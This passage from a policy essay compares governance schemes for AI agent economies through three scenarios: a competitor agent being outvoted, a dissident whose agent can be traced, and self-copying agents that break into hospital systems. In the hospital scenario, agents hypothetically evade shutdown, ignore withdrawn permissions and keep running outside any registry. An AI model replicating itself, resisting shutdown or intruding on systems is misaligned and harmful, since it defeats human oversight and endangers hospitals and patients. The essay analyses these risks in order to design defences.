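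In AgentCity, Muse's competitors could outvote it. If 60 of 100 agents took part, 31 could vote to give a task capability requirements that Muse didn't meet. The automatic check covers budgets, feasibility, the separation of powers and consistency between tasks, but not fairness to competitors. Another rule limits how much of the work any one agent can win, but it doesn't guarantee newcomers any work.

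Every arrangement in which shops or competing agents control admission fails in this case. A competition authority could make Amazon justify the refusal, and Pattison and colleagues would also put the burden on Amazon, but Amazon could appeal to a court. The process might take years, and in the meantime Muse's users would shop elsewhere or without Muse.

### A dissident's agent

Suppose a dissident's agent collects videos of police violence and sends them to foreign journalists, and the dissident's government calls this a crime. A traceable chain of permission is then dangerous because it leads to the dissident. Chaffer's credentials carry this danger even if only a registrar knows the name behind them.

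Singular governance, in which one organisation sets the rules, does not protect a dissident if the government can compel that organisation. It may have to cut off the dissident's agent within hours, and any appeal would go to the courts of the government that gave the order. A federation with members in several countries is harder for one government to control, and its arbitrators could sit abroad, but members inside the country would still have to obey the government.

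AgentCity may be worse because it permanently records each agent's link to its owner on a public blockchain. If the police learned which account belonged to the dissident, they could read the agent's recorded history, and a later ruling by the panel couldn't erase it.

*Virtual Agent Economies* describes the best protection for a dissident's agent, a zero-knowledge proof that would let it show that it belonged to an approved group without revealing its owner. Using a new proof for each interaction would make the agent's actions hard to connect. But the paper also proposes a ban on unregistered agents, which is a serious threat to the dissident because a government could refuse to register the agent and then prosecute anyone who dealt with it.

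A dissident using an AI agent is safest in an open environment, where nobody can cancel the agent everywhere. The government could still block local connections or arrest the dissident.

### Agents that keep causing damage

Suppose a group of agents breaks into hospitals' computers, and each agent copies itself to one new machine a day. The authorities would have to stop at least half of the agents every day to keep their number from growing. An arrangement can't do this if most of the agents never joined it, however quickly it acts.

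Singular governance works very well when one organisation runs all the agents and still controls them, because it can limit their number and spending beforehand and shut them down at once. Reid and colleagues think that self-copying agents that evade shutdown are at the limit of what an organisation's own controls can handle.

The other arrangements have less control over agents that have escaped. Under Chaffer's division, a principal can withdraw permission, but the agents may ignore this. A federation can expel them, but they can carry on outside it. The boundary around an agent market helps only if the agents started inside it.

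AgentCity's human panel can freeze an agent's dealings there and take the owner's deposit, but it can't turn off the computer the agent runs on. Ruan and Zhang accept that an owner willing to lose money can keep up an attack until someone detects it, and that no defence remains if most of the agents are hostile and the panel has failed.

In an open environment, each hospital can defend only itself. This is the strongest case for a state's emergency order, because officials can tell model providers, cloud companies and internet providers to act together within hours. Owners of harmless agents affected by the order would need a quick way to appeal afterwards. Machines abroad would keep running unless another government helped.

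### Protecting the dissident and the hospitals

The hospitals need someone who can find and stop agents across the network, but the dissident is safer if no one has that power. Most of the proposals serve the hospitals better, because they make agents easier to trace and barely cover cases where the authority doing the tracing is the problem.

Stopping an agent doesn't require knowing who owns it, so one body could have the power to stop agents and another the power to identify their owners. For example, a network operator might freeze an agent for 48 hours on technical evidence of a break-in, and the freeze would end unless a court extended it. A registrar in another country could keep the owner's name secret until a court there was satisfied that the agent had caused real harm. A government that merely disliked the videos would have no technical evidence to offer. But if the dissident's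 agent had copied the videos from a police server, the same kind of evidence used to protect hospitals would count against it, and a judge would have to decide whether exposing the violence justified the break-in.
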